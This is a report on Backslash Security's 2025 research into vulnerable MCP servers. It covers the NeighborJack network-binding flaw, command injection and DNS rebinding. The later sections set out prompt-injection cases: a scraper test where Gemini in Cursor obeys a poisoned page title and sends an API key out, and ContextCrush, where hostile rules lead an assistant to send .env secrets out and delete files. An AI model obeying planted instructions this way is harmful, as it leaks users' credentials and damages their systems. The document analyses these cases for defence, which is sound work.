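# Backslash Security's 2025 research on vulnerable MCP servers and "NeighborJack"

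## What Backslash scanned and what it reported

In June 2025, Backslash Security, an Israeli software security company, gave the name "NeighborJack" to a flaw in Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. These programs give AI assistants access to tools and data, such as files, databases or a command line, and many run on the user's own computer. A server with the flaw accepts connections from any machine on the same local network, such as a café's Wi-Fi. Backslash researchers analysed the code of more than 7,000 publicly available servers and found hundreds with this flaw, dozens that let a caller run operating system commands on the host machine, and several with both. The company also warned that hostile text can reach an AI model through a server, and it opened a free public database that rates servers for risk.

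### What an MCP server does

MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before then, developers had to build a custom connector for every new data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a single protocol instead. A developer writes one server for a data source, such as Slack, Google Drive or a Postgres database, and any AI application that supports MCP can use it.

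The worked example in the Model Context Protocol documentation, a question about the weather, shows all the parts. When the AI application connects to a server, it creates a client to maintain that connection, so an application with five servers has five clients. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of its tools, which are functions it can run at the model's request. Each tool is listed with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The application adds this list to what the model can read.

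Now the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model outputs a call to the `weather_current` tool, with the city and units as arguments. The application intercepts the call and passes it to the right client, which sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message. The server runs the function and returns the result, in this case as text. The application adds that text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

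Two features of this loop matter for everything Backslash looked at. First, the model reads text from the server, in both tool descriptions and results, and sometimes follows instructions that an attacker has hidden there. Second, the server is an ordinary program that usually runs with the same rights as the person who started it, so if one of its tools can delete files, it can delete that person's files.

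### Two ways to connect

The messages have the same form on every connection, but they can be sent by two standard methods, called transports. NeighborJack can arise with only one of them.

With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a subprocess. The two exchange lines of text through the server's standard input and output, the channels a command-line program uses to read typed text and print results. This transport opens no network port, so other computers on the network can't use it to connect to the server.

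With the HTTP transport, the server is an independent process that listens for connections on a network port and can handle several clients at once. Companies use this transport to offer remote servers. For example, Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, runs its official MCP server on its own platform. A developer can also run an HTTP server on a laptop, but then someone has to choose which address it listens on. If it listens on 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, only programs on the same computer can reach it. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through any of the computer's network interfaces, including Wi-Fi. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends 127.0.0.1 for servers that run locally and proper authentication for all connections. It says servers "should" do these things, which is weaker in a specification than "must".

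The protocol has changed considerably since the scan. For HTTP traffic, its first version used Server-Sent Events (SSE), which Streamable HTTP has since replaced. On the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a July 2026 revision that formally deprecates the older transport, gives developers a year to move away from it, and removes the opening handshake between client and server. According to the same announcement, the main development kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. However, in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the standard transports are still stdio and an HTTP option, now Streamable HTTP, so a developer can still put a local server on the wrong address.

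### The company and its scan

Shahar Man and Yossi Pik, who met while working at the software company SAP, founded Backslash in 2022, according to CTech's *Backslash Security raises $19 million Series A*. The company is based in Tel Aviv and had raised $27 million by February 2026, according to Arghire's *Backslash Raises $19 Million to Secure Vibe Coding*. It sells a security platform for "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write software from a plain-language description. The platform covers MCP servers, and in December 2025 the company launched a commercial product specifically for using them safely (Backslash Security, 2025).

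Backslash sells a remedy for the danger it reported. This is normal in the security industry, where vendors do much of the published research. It doesn't suggest the findings are false, but it does make it more important that outsiders can check the numbers.

Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025), two members of Backslash's research team, described the scan in a blog post on 25 June 2025 (*Threat Research*). They had analysed the code of "locally-executed" servers, which users download and run on their own machines, and wrote that they had covered "about half of what is available" so far. According to Backslash's accompanying press release, the company had examined more than 7,000 of the more than 15,000 servers in existence. These servers were spread across several public directories. Bismut (2025), in *Introducing The Backslash MCP Server Security Hub*, named mcp.so, PulseMCP and a list kept by Docker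 among others, and noted that most of the servers did not come from verified publishers.

The researchers examined source code. They did not search networks for running servers or try to connect to anyone's machine. A scan of this kind can find code that would open a server to the local network if somebody ran it, but it can't show how many people run it or on what sort of network. It also counts each server once, whether it is an abandoned project or a tool with many users.

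Besides looking for mistakes, the researchers checked the code for five signs of deliberate malice:

- Tool poisoning: the author hides instructions to the AI model in a tool's description.
- Rug pull: an attacker's code replaces the tool's logic at runtime, after the user has accepted the tool.
- Tool shadowing: a malicious tool overrides a legitimate one and takes its place.
- Data exfiltration: the code deliberately sends sensitive data, such as passwords or access tokens, to an outside party.
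- Malicious backdoor: the code deliberately gives someone unauthorised or lasting access to the machine.

Naamnih and Ginzburg wrote that the search "did not yield obviously malicious MCPs". That is fairly reassuring for a collection of several thousand programs, most of them from unverified publishers, and it got much less attention than the flaws did. But the scan could have missed less obvious threats. Someone planning a rug pull can publish clean code and fetch the harmful part later, leaving little to find in the published code. Shadowing is also hard to detect this way, since it may depend on which other servers the user has installed.

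### The counts

The researchers found mainly two kinds of carelessness. The most common was NeighborJack, with "hundreds" of servers whose code explicitly bound them to 0.0.0.0. The second was code that allows arbitrary command execution on the host, with "dozens" of instances. "Several" servers had both problems, so anyone on the same network could take over the machine. Neither the blog post nor the press release gives more exact numbers.

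Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of MCP Servers at Risk of RCE and Data Leaks* (RCE stands for remote code execution) put the second group at "around 70", though it described the group more loosely, as having severe flaws "including unchecked input handling and excessive permissions". The figure is compatible with "dozens" and may well have come directly from Backslash, but it isn't in either of the company's own texts.

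Seventy servers out of 7,000 is 1%. "Hundreds" is much vaguer. If it means 200, about 3% of the servers had the NeighborJack flaw, and if it means 900, about 13% did. At 3%, a developer who installs five servers picked at random has roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting at least one that is open to the network. At 13%, the chance is about even.

If the two flaws were unrelated, and 70 servers had one while between 200 and 900 had the other, chance alone would put between two and nine servers in both groups. The reported overlap of "several" servers fits that range, so we can't tell from the published counts whether developers who are careless about networks are also careless about commands.

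Naamnih and Ginzburg gave no error rate for the scanner and did not say whether anyone checked the flagged servers by hand. Even a low error rate matters when flaws are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless servers would raise about 70 false alarms over 7,000 servers, as many as the whole command execution group in Infosecurity Magazine's account. A scanner could also easily miss a server that takes the address 0.0.0.0 from a library's default setting, because the address isn't written in the server's own code.

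The posts also don't list the affected servers, partly for a good reason. Backslash was handling its findings about verified publishers through responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a developer about a flaw before telling the public. Its database, the MCP Server Security Hub, did have entries for servers from unverified publishers, but outsiders could not use it to reconstruct the totals because the other findings were held back. The researchers also did not explain how they chose which half of the servers to examine first. If they started with the popular ones, or with those listed in one directory, the other half could look quite different, so doubling the counts to get a figure for all 15,000 would be a guess.

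The main finding is still believable. Binding to 0.0.0.0 is a common and easy mistake, and 7,000 hastily written programs could easily include hundreds of cases of it. The posts establish that both flaws existed in worrying numbers, but they don't support a precise rate.

### What the press made of it

Several outlets reported larger or more alarming figures than Backslash did, and those articles still appear in search results. Readers can trace each error by comparing the article with the company's own text.

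In ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities*, Emma Woollacott wrote that around half of the 15,000-plus servers in existence were "dangerously misconfigured or carelessly built". The Backslash post uses those words for "a startling number" of servers. It gives half as the share of all servers that the team examined, not the share found to have these problems. Half of 15,000 is 7,500, at least seven times as many servers as "hundreds" can reasonably mean.

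SC Media's *Misconfigured MCP servers prevalent, analysis shows* makes a different mistake. It reported that more than 7,000 servers were exposed to the internet, which means that a stranger anywhere could connect to 7,000 running machines. Nobody had tested that. Backslash had called the servers publicly available, in the sense that anyone could download the code. The mistake probably came from the wording of the Infosecurity Magazine article that SC Media cited, which described the 7,000 as "currently accessible on the public Web". That phrase can just about be read the way Backslash meant it. The flaw that Backslash did report opens a server to the local network, and a home or office router will normally block connections from further away.

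David Ramel's *MCP Servers Hit by 'NeighborJack' Vulnerability and More* (Virtualization Review, 2025) describes the two flaws accurately, but it opens by saying that threat actors "are hitting MCP servers with a variety of attacks" and attributes this to the Backslash report, which reported no attacks. The article also reproduces the five malicious patterns that the researchers had looked for, a list that could easily be mistaken for attacks already happening.

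The same confusion appears in an AI news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor sorts news into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm is plausible but has not occurred. Its entry on the Backslash research, *Widespread Vulnerabilities in AI MCP Servers Expose Organizations to Security Risks* (2025), is labelled an "AI incident". The AI-generated justification is that the flaws are "already present and exploitable". Of the four news articles filed under the entry, two are labelled incidents, and the other two, from Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media, are labelled hazards on the grounds that no one had reported actual exploitation or harm.

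"Hazard" is the better label because an exploitable flaw is not in itself a harm, and Backslash named no victim or attacker. The OECD page also has a notice that its contents do not represent the organisation's official views, so citing the entry as an OECD finding that an incident took place would be wrong.

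## NeighborJack and command execution: the two flaws that the scan counted

### What a server listens on

A computer usually has several network addresses. A laptop in a café might have the address 192.168.1.23 on the Wi-Fi, and like every computer it also has 127.0.0.1, which works only inside the machine. To receive connections, a program registers an address and a port with the operating system, a step called binding. The port is a number, such as 8000, that distinguishes the program from others on the same computer.

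An MCP server that binds to 127.0.0.1 receives connections only from programs on the same computer. A neighbour who tries port 8000 at the computer's Wi-Fi address, 192.168.1.23, gets no answer from the server, and one who tries 127.0.0.1 reaches their own laptop. If the server binds to 0.0.0.0, which means "all of this computer's addresses", it also receives connections that arrive over the Wi-Fi. The user's own AI application works equally well either way, so the user has no obvious sign that the server is open to others.

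A stdio server has no network port, so other machines on the same network can't connect to it unless a bridge relays HTTP requests to it. In that case, exposure depends on the address the bridge binds to.

### The café example

Naamnih and Ginzburg illustrated NeighborJack with a developer who is coding in a café while an MCP server runs unnoticed on the laptop. Someone at a nearby table connects to the server, impersonates its tools and runs operations on the developer's behalf. For the connection to work, all of these have to be true:

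- The server uses the HTTP transport and listens on 0.0.0.0 or on the laptop's Wi-Fi address.
- The server is running at the time. This is more likely than it sounds, because an HTTP server is an independent process and can keep running long after the developer has finished with it.
- The laptop's firewall lets the connection in. Some firewalls block incoming connections unless the user has approved the program.
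- The café's Wi-Fi passes traffic from one guest's device to another's. Many public networks block this.
- The server doesn't ask for a password or access token.

The neighbour can then scan the network for open ports, ask the server for its list of tools and call one. They don't need an AI model to do this. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from the web security software company PortSwigger, points out that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them.

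The neighbour's access depends on the server's tools, which might only report the weather or might read the developer's files. Naamnih and Ginzburg compared the flaw to leaving a laptop open and unlocked for everyone in the room, which is fair only if the server has powerful tools. Connecting to the server lets the neighbour call its tools but not impersonate them. To impersonate one, they would need a tool that lets them change the server's own files.

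### Why developers choose 0.0.0.0

Developers often have a good reason to make a server listen on 0.0.0.0. Many run servers in containers, which are isolated environments that package a program with everything it needs. A container has its own network addresses, so 127.0.0.1 inside it refers to the container itself, not to the computer it runs on. If a server listens only there, even the developer's own AI application normally can't reach it. The usual solution is to listen on 0.0.0.0 inside the container and use the container software, such as Docker, to control who can connect from outside.

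Developers have long argued over whether servers should listen on all interfaces or only on localhost. Ortus Solutions' *BL-1093*, a ticket for a small web server unrelated to MCP, argues for all interfaces because Docker and WSL (a way to run Linux inside Windows) can't reach services bound to localhost. The ticket concedes that this is "a bit presumptuous" towards users who don't want their development server open to others. One developer replied that he "vehemently" opposed the change and expected it to become a security problem they would have to undo.

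When a server runs in a container, the setting that determines who can connect is usually outside the server's code. If a developer publishes the container's port as `8000:8000`, Docker listens on all the host computer's network interfaces, and the neighbour may be able to connect. With `127.0.0.1:8000:8000`, only programs on the host can connect. headlessmode's *rigscore network exposure*, the documentation for a tool that checks such settings, recommends the second form.

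So 0.0.0.0 in source code is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that anyone could reach a machine. Scanners commonly look for this text. For example, AWS's *Hardcoded interface binding* describes a rule that flags it as a medium-severity problem. Such a rule can't account for the firewall, the network or how someone will start the container. Naamnih and Ginzburg did not say how many of their "hundreds" of servers were meant for containers. The same code can also be more dangerous than the café example suggests, because on a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, it can open the server to the whole internet.

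### The defaults in the software kits

Other developers used 0.0.0.0 because it was the default in their software kit, as it once was in the official MCP kit for Python. Aikido (2025), a security company, reported in an advisory on 23 May 2025 that versions 0.8.0 to 1.9.0 bound to all interfaces by default when running locally. The kit's release notes, which the automatic update tool Dependabot reproduced in *Bump mcp from 1.7.1 to 1.9.3*, confirm that version 1.9.1 changed the default to 127.0.0.1 "to align with security recommendations".

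The fix came roughly a month before Backslash published its findings. It could not have changed the servers that Backslash counted, because their code sets 0.0.0.0 explicitly, which overrides any default. The old default matters more for servers that relied on it, which a search for 0.0.0.0 would miss.

FastMCP, a standalone framework that the company Prefect maintains, had the same default. Its first version became part of the official Python kit in 2024, according to Prefect's *FastMCP v2*, so the name can also refer to a component of that kit. An early version of the standalone framework's documentation lists 0.0.0.0 as the default address for the SSE transport, while FastMCP's later settings page lists 127.0.0.1. In both versions a server uses stdio unless the developer chooses another transport, so the old default affected only people who had switched to HTTP.

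Not everyone has followed. Manufact's documentation for mcp-use, another framework for building servers, still listed 0.0.0.0 as the default in 2026.

### The specification's localhost rule

Backslash's advice to listen on 127.0.0.1 matched a rule already in the first Model Context Protocol specification, from November 2024, that local servers "SHOULD bind only to localhost". The July 2026 version, in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, repeats the sentence word for word. The rule is still a "should", although the same list uses "must" for another check.

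The weaker word, "should", is easy to defend because a strict rule would forbid some setups that can be safe. For example, a server in a container on a developer's laptop runs locally, but it usually has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to be useful. However, "should" also lets SDK and server developers ignore the advice, and the official Python SDK went against it for several versions.

The mistake is also older than MCP, although the name "NeighborJack" is new. The public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as "Binding to an Unrestricted IP Address". OpenTelemetry, a widely used project for collecting performance data from software, began discussing its own 0.0.0.0 default in September 2022 and switched to localhost in June 2024, according to the project's *Hardening the Collector Episode 1*.

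### Why localhost is not enough

A server on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections from any program on the same computer, including the web browser, which runs code from every website the user visits. The same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops a page from one site from reading another site's responses, normally protects local servers. The browser tells sites apart by their protocol, name and port, not by the IP addresses behind the names.

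DNS rebinding exploits this gap. DNS is the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and whoever owns a name decides which address it leads to. Tenable's *AI Security*, a blog post from another security company, explains how the attack works against an MCP server:

1. The user visits a malicious website, and the browser runs the page's code.
2. The code opens a connection back to the attacker's own site, which the same-origin policy allows.
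3. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the site's name now leads to the address of the MCP server.
4. The browser reconnects to the same name and reaches the MCP server instead. Since the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the server's responses as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read them.

The page can now list and call the server's tools. The attacker can be anywhere, and a firewall that blocks incoming connections won't stop the attack, because the connection starts inside the user's browser.

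The server can detect a rebinding attack by checking the request's headers. A web request carries a Host header, which contains the hostname from the requested URL, and often an Origin header, which identifies the site whose code sent the request. After rebinding, these headers still contain the attacker's domain name, so a local server that accepts only requests addressed to localhost will reject the attacker's requests. The specification has required servers to validate the Origin header since November 2024.

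The official Python kit nevertheless left this protection off by default for another year. The flaw was designated CVE-2025-66416 on 2 December 2025, and version 1.23.0 fixed it. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attack was possible only against an HTTP server that ran on localhost without authentication, used the kit's FastMCP component and lacked its optional security settings. Stdio servers were unaffected. The entry lists GitHub's severity score of 7.6 out of 10.

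GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) explains that the new default applies only when the server's host setting is 127.0.0.1 or localhost, so a server on 0.0.0.0 doesn't get the protection automatically. It also says that developers who use the kit's lower-level components must still configure the protection themselves.

### A safer default that broke things

The check can also block legitimate requests to public servers. If a company runs its server at mcp.example.com, requests to it carry that name, and a server that accepts only "localhost" rejects them all. Model Context Protocol's *Deploy & scale*, part of the Python kit's documentation, warns developers about this and tells them to list the names they use. One project reported in Glama's *MCP 1.23.x DNS Rebinding Protection Fix* that the new default had broken its container deployments. Its code had never set a host, so the kit defaulted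 to localhost and turned the protection on.

The standalone FastMCP had the same difficulty. Version 3.4.3, released on 5 July 2026, began checking the Host and Origin headers. Three days later, version 3.4.4 made the check optional again because it had changed how existing deployments behaved, according to FastMCP's *Changelog*. FastMCP's *HTTP Deployment*, part of the version 4 documentation, still describes the protection as opt-in for compatibility.

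FastMCP offers an "auto" setting that protects servers bound to localhost and leaves most other deployments alone. Making it the default could break a common arrangement in which a public-facing proxy forwards requests to a server on the same machine, because that server listens on localhost while its requests carry a public name.

The official kit made the better choice, I would say, if one cares mainly about the people Backslash was writing for.

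If a company's server has a faulty check, it refuses every connection and somebody soon investigates. But a developer has no reason to look for the setting when an optional check stays off on their laptop, because nothing visibly fails.

### Command injection

The second flaw that Backslash counted concerns what a tool does with its input once a request has arrived. Many tools work by running another program, and a convenient way to do that is to pass a line of text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Take a tool that counts the lines in a file. In Python, a careless version might contain this:

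```python
subprocess.run("wc -l " + filename, shell=True)
```

If the caller sends `notes.txt`, the shell runs `wc -l notes.txt` and counts the lines. If the caller sends `notes.txt; echo hello`, the shell treats the semicolon as the end of the first command, so it counts the lines and then prints "hello". `echo hello` is harmless, but the caller could put any other command after the file name, and the shell would run it with all the rights of the person who started the server.

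The safe version doesn't use a shell:

```python
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", filename])
```

Python now starts `wc` directly and gives it the caller's text as a single argument. The semicolon has no special meaning, so `wc` looks for a file named "notes.txt; echo hello", doesn't find one and reports an error. The two hyphens make `wc` treat whatever follows as a file name, even if it begins with a hyphen, as an option does.

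Web developers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. Tenable suggests that one reason it has returned in MCP servers is that developers assume only the AI model will call the server and expect it to send sensible values. But anyone who can reach an HTTP server can write the request by hand, and an attacker may also be able to influence what the model sends.

### Three problems under one heading

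Naamnih and Ginzburg called their second category "Excessive Permissions & OS Injection" and attributed it to careless use of subprocesses, unchecked input or "security bugs like path traversal". These are separate problems that need different fixes.

Command injection, as in the line-counting tool, is a programming error. The tool is meant to do one narrow job, but a caller can make it run other commands. The developer can fix the error without taking anything away from legitimate users.

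Path traversal is also an error, but it involves files. Suppose a tool should read only from a folder called `project`, and it adds the caller's text to the end of that folder's name. The sequence `../` means "one folder up", so a caller who sends `../diary.txt` gets a file from outside the folder. To prevent this, the tool should work out the full path first and check that it still lies inside `project`. Path traversal doesn't run commands by itself, but if the tool also writes files, an attacker might overwrite a file that the computer later runs.

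The last problem is a tool that has too much power by design. In Backslash's code example, a function takes a string called `command`, runs it in the shell and returns the output. An attacker doesn't need to inject anything, because the tool is meant to run whatever it receives. Cleaning up the input won't make it safe, because there is no clear line between the commands it should accept and those it shouldn't. The developer has to restrict who can call it, limit it to a short list of commands, or run it in a container where it can do little damage.

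A programmer may want an AI assistant to run tests or install software, and a command tool over stdio gives the assistant the intended access. Naamnih and Ginzburg did not divide their "dozens" of cases among the three problems, so some may be tools that work exactly as described. These still deserve a warning, but a user can see the risk from the description, whereas a tool described as only counting lines can contain an injection flaw.

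### When one server has both flaws

Each flaw does limited damage on its own. A neighbour who reaches a server with harmless tools gains little, and a neighbour can't directly reach a command flaw in a stdio server. When a server has both flaws, the neighbour can connect without a password, call the flawed tool and run commands on the developer's laptop. Naamnih and Ginzburg called this a "toxic combination" that gives full control of the machine, though the commands usually run only with the developer's own rights. Those rights are enough to read the developer's files and steal any passwords or access keys stored in them.

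A well-known case occurred in Anthropic's own MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. Although not an MCP server itself, it includes a proxy that relays messages to those servers. Tenable found that in vulnerable versions the proxy listened on all interfaces by default and ran commands for callers who had not logged in. Its researchers demonstrated this by sending a command that made the computer wait ten seconds. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes how a malicious web page could attack the same proxy through the developer's browser, so even a developer working alone at home was at risk.

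Backslash's recommendations to developers interrupt the attack at different points:

| Backslash's advice | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use stdio for local tools | Connections from neighbours and from web pages, since there is no port | Harmful input that arrives through the AI model |
| If a local server needs SSE, restrict it to 127.0.0.1 | Direct connections from neighbours | DNS rebinding, and other programs on the same computer |
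| Allow only authorised callers | Tool calls by anyone without a valid login or token | Misuse through the user's own AI application |
| Validate input before using it in a command | Command injection | Tools designed to run any command |
| Limit file access to chosen folders | Path traversal | Damage inside those folders |
| Keep secrets out of tool responses | Theft of passwords and tokens through a tool's output | Anything else the tool can do |

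The list omits checking the Host and Origin headers. A developer who follows the second row and does nothing more blocks other people on the café's network, but not a malicious web page.

Software can also enforce some of this advice. The command-line version of mcp-router, a program that gathers several MCP servers behind one address, used to listen on all interfaces and required a token only if the user asked for one. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-81094*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, version 0.6.3 listens on localhost by default and refuses to start on any other address without a token. Users can still allow network access, but they can no longer accidentally open every server behind the router to others on the network.

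## Poisoned context: the web scraper test and Context7

### How text becomes an instruction

An MCP server can use stdio, check all its input and still carry an attack, because the AI model reads whatever the server's tools return. A language model receives the application's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one long text. The application can label these parts, and developers train models to respect the labels, but the model has no separate channel for commands. If a web page contains a sentence telling the reader to send it a password, the model may treat the sentence as part of the page or act on it. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) write in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* that language models "cannot perfectly distinguish between instructions and data".

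Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the model will read it later, such as on a web page. Context poisoning is a broader term that also covers false text containing no instructions. In *External Data Sources + MCP Servers = Potential New Risks*, Backslash co-founder Yossi Pik (2025) warned that poisoned material could lead an assistant to suggest insecure code or recommend outdated software libraries.

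Prompt injection resembles command injection, but it is harder to prevent. A programmer can prevent command injection completely because a shell follows fixed rules, while nobody has found an equally reliable fix for language models. The server's code may also contain no error to fix, since a tool can correctly return the title of a web page even when that title contains a malicious prompt.

This makes the risk hard to measure by scanning code. A scanner could count the servers that fetch text from outside, but Naamnih and Ginzburg gave no such figure. Backslash's evidence is one experiment and one disclosure about a popular product.

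### The web scraper test

The experiment appeared on 24 June 2025, the day before the scan results, in Backslash's *Simulating a Context-Poisoning Vulnerable MCP Server* (2025). It went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a small MCP server with a web-scraping tool, which reads a web page and returns its title and other details.
2. They built a website that looked like an ordinary blog post and put instructions for an AI model in the page's title.
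3. A user asked the code editor Cursor to run the tool on that page. The tool returned the title, and Cursor added it to the model's context.
4. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instructions and ran a command through Cursor's built-in terminal tool. The researchers had encoded the command so that its purpose wasn't obvious.
5. The command read an OpenAI API key from one of Cursor's settings files and sent it to the researchers' server. Anyone with such a key can use the owner's OpenAI account and run up charges.

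The scraper couldn't run commands or read the settings file. It passed the text to Cursor, which had the access needed to act on it. The user saw normal-looking output while the key appeared on a page the researchers had made to display stolen keys.

Backslash described the destination as an external site, but the encoded command in its post sends the key to port 3000 on localhost, so in that version the key never left the test machine. This hardly weakens the demonstration, since an attacker could substitute an outside address and the command would work unless something blocked the connection.

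The lack of a success rate is more serious. The researchers tested one model, on a server they had written for the test, and didn't report how many attempts they made. They acknowledged that other models might have done better or worse. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried 314 attack texts on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, and found success rates of up to 84%. That makes it unlikely that Backslash's result was a fluke, but we still don't know how often the scraper attack would work.

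### What the user could see

The post is inconsistent about whether the user was warned. Backslash first wrote that Cursor had sent the key without notifying the user, then explained that Cursor always displays the terminal commands it runs. The application controls this display, so the model can't turn it off. But Cursor didn't keep a history of commands by default, so a user who missed one couldn't look it up later.

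MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has since added the test to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue covers attackers' techniques and the defences against them, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. The entry, AML.CS0045, dates from January 2026 and is classed as an "Exercise" rather than an "Incident".

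According to the MITRE ATLAS entry, Cursor asks the user for permission before it runs the command, which could stop the attack. Backslash's post describes a weaker protection, mentioning a display but no request for permission. The entry also describes the theft of credentials files, although the command in the post took one key from one file.

Huang and colleagues likewise report that Cursor requires approval for terminal commands by default, but that users get tired of clicking and may approve a whole batch without reading it. Even a careful user would have had trouble judging this command, because most of it was a long string of seemingly random characters.

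### Rules written for the model

Backslash's defence was a set of written rules that Cursor places ahead of the user's requests. The rules told the model to be suspicious of commands that arrive through MCP servers. When the researchers ran the scraper again, the attack failed, and Backslash said that the client "has been secured".

One failed attack doesn't show that the rules stopped it. If the attack normally works 70% of the time, it will fail 30% of the time without any rules.

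The researchers themselves gave good reasons for doubt. Models have built-in rules that users can't see, providers can change them without notice, and the same model can respond differently from one run to the next. Backslash concluded that "deterministic solutions are necessary", meaning protections that work the same way every time. Written rules can't offer this because they are more text in the model's input. They may make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but it still can.

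The researchers also argued that protection belongs in the client. If every server had to clean the text it returned, every developer would have to write a similar filter, and users would depend on how well each one had done it. The researchers cited the end-to-end principle from network design, which favours putting such functions at the ends of a connection. An AI application handles the results from all its servers, so one safeguard there can cover them all. This is a good argument for putting a safeguard in the client, but the only one the researchers tried there was the written rules.

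The choice of client seems to matter. Huang and colleagues compared seven clients and rated the risk from prompt injection as low to medium for Claude Desktop and Claude Code, medium to high for Cursor, and high for Cline, another coding assistant. They based these ratings on existing studies and reports. Their own tests hid instructions in tool descriptions, so the results don't directly show how each client would handle a hostile web page.

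### Context7 and the unnamed popular tool

In their June post, Naamnih and Ginzburg mentioned a finding they could not yet release. A harmless-looking public document could set off a chain of compromises after an MCP server passed it to a model. They attributed the problem to the configuration of the data source, not the server's code. It affected a "very popular tool" with tens of thousands of users, and Backslash was working with the tool's vendor on disclosure.

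Seven weeks later, on 14 August, Pik published a post about Context7, a server that gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Context7 had more than 25,000 stars on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, where users star projects they like. Microsoft included it in a selected list of servers for its code editor, VS Code. Backslash had found ways to poison AI-written code through Context7 and had begun disclosing them to its maker, Upstash.

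Context7 is probably the unnamed tool from June, because it was popular, it passed public documents to models, and Backslash again placed the fault outside the server. But Pik did not say the two findings were the same, and other popular servers also fetch public documents. He also gave no technical details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the August finding was.

He called the finding a structural issue rather than "a vulnerability in Context7 per se", and said no MCP server could fully solve it. The server, he said, connects outside material to an AI agent but has no information about or control over what the agent will do with it. Documentation that is harmless in a chat window might be dangerous in an assistant that can run commands.

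Upstash had already told users, in a disclaimer that Pik quoted, that the community contributes the documentation and that Context7 "cannot guarantee the accuracy, completeness, or security" of it. Upstash also gave each library a trust score and planned to require people to sign up before they could add a source.

Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7*, an engineer's account on the Upstash website, explains what goes into the scores. For a GitHub repository, the signals include the age of the owner's account, its followers and the stars across its projects. For a website, they include encryption and links from other sites. When several libraries have similar content, a high score can move one up the rankings.

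These signals measure reputation, which helps against throwaway accounts but is little evidence of what the text contains. An attacker who takes over a respected project also gains its reputation. Context7 also marks some libraries as "verified", and a library can qualify if its owner claims it. The mark may therefore indicate who controls the documentation without showing that anyone has checked it.

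### ContextCrush

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Noma found a flaw in Context7, which they called ContextCrush. The platform let a library's owner write custom rules to help AI assistants use its documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 delivered these rules without any filtering.

An attacker could register a library, add hostile rules and wait for a developer's assistant to ask about it. In Noma's test, the developer asked only for documentation, but the assistant looked for `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and sent their contents to a repository the researchers controlled. It then deleted local files as a supposed clean-up.

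Noma reported the flaw on 18 February. Upstash started work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that cleaned the rules and added other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack. By then Context7 had about 50,000 GitHub stars, roughly twice as many as in August.

The official vulnerability record followed in August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected and gives a severity of 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The security company VulnCheck assigned that score, whereas Infosecurity Magazine described the flaw as critical. The score is based on no direct harm to Context7 itself and high potential harm to the systems connected to it.

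VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* classes ContextCrush as a failure to neutralise input before using it to prompt a language model. This is in tension with Pik's view, although he was writing about an earlier finding and the two may have worked differently. A server can't make a model ignore every hostile sentence, but Upstash could stop passing on strangers' rules unchecked, and did so within five days. Calling the whole problem structural can make such fixes seem less worthwhile than they are.

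### Who can prevent these attacks?

If strangers can edit a document, its owner can help prevent poisoning by restricting who may change it. This doesn't work when the attacker owns the source, as in both the scraper test and Noma's demonstration.

A server can filter what it passes on. Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* describes a classifier that examines each piece of public documentation and keeps flagged content out of the index. This is difficult because ordinary documentation is full of instructions, including commands to run. Upstash acknowledges that prompt injection "is a real risk" and says it blocks code snippets its detector flags with high confidence, which suggests that some suspicious snippets flagged with less confidence get through. None of these descriptions includes an error rate.

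Users can limit themselves to servers and sources they trust. Cursor's developers recommended this in 2025 after the security company Zenity reported a similar attack, in which hostile text reached Cursor through a server for Jira, a system for tracking work. They called the attack "a known issue" and told users to stick to servers that access trusted content, according to Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security. Pik similarly advised companies to keep central lists of approved sources and to check incoming content with a gateway, a type of product that Backslash sells. Upstash lets teams name the sources they accept, or admit only GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars. A list of named sources is safer, since stars measure popularity, but someone has to maintain it. Users who want a scraper to read unfamiliar websites can't use such a list.

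The client is in the best position to limit the damage because it controls what the model can do after reading hostile text. Willison argues that this kind of data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and that the only defence he knows is removing one of the three. In the scraper test, Cursor could have prevented the theft by stopping the model from reading the settings file or by blocking the outgoing connection, even though the model followed the hostile instructions.

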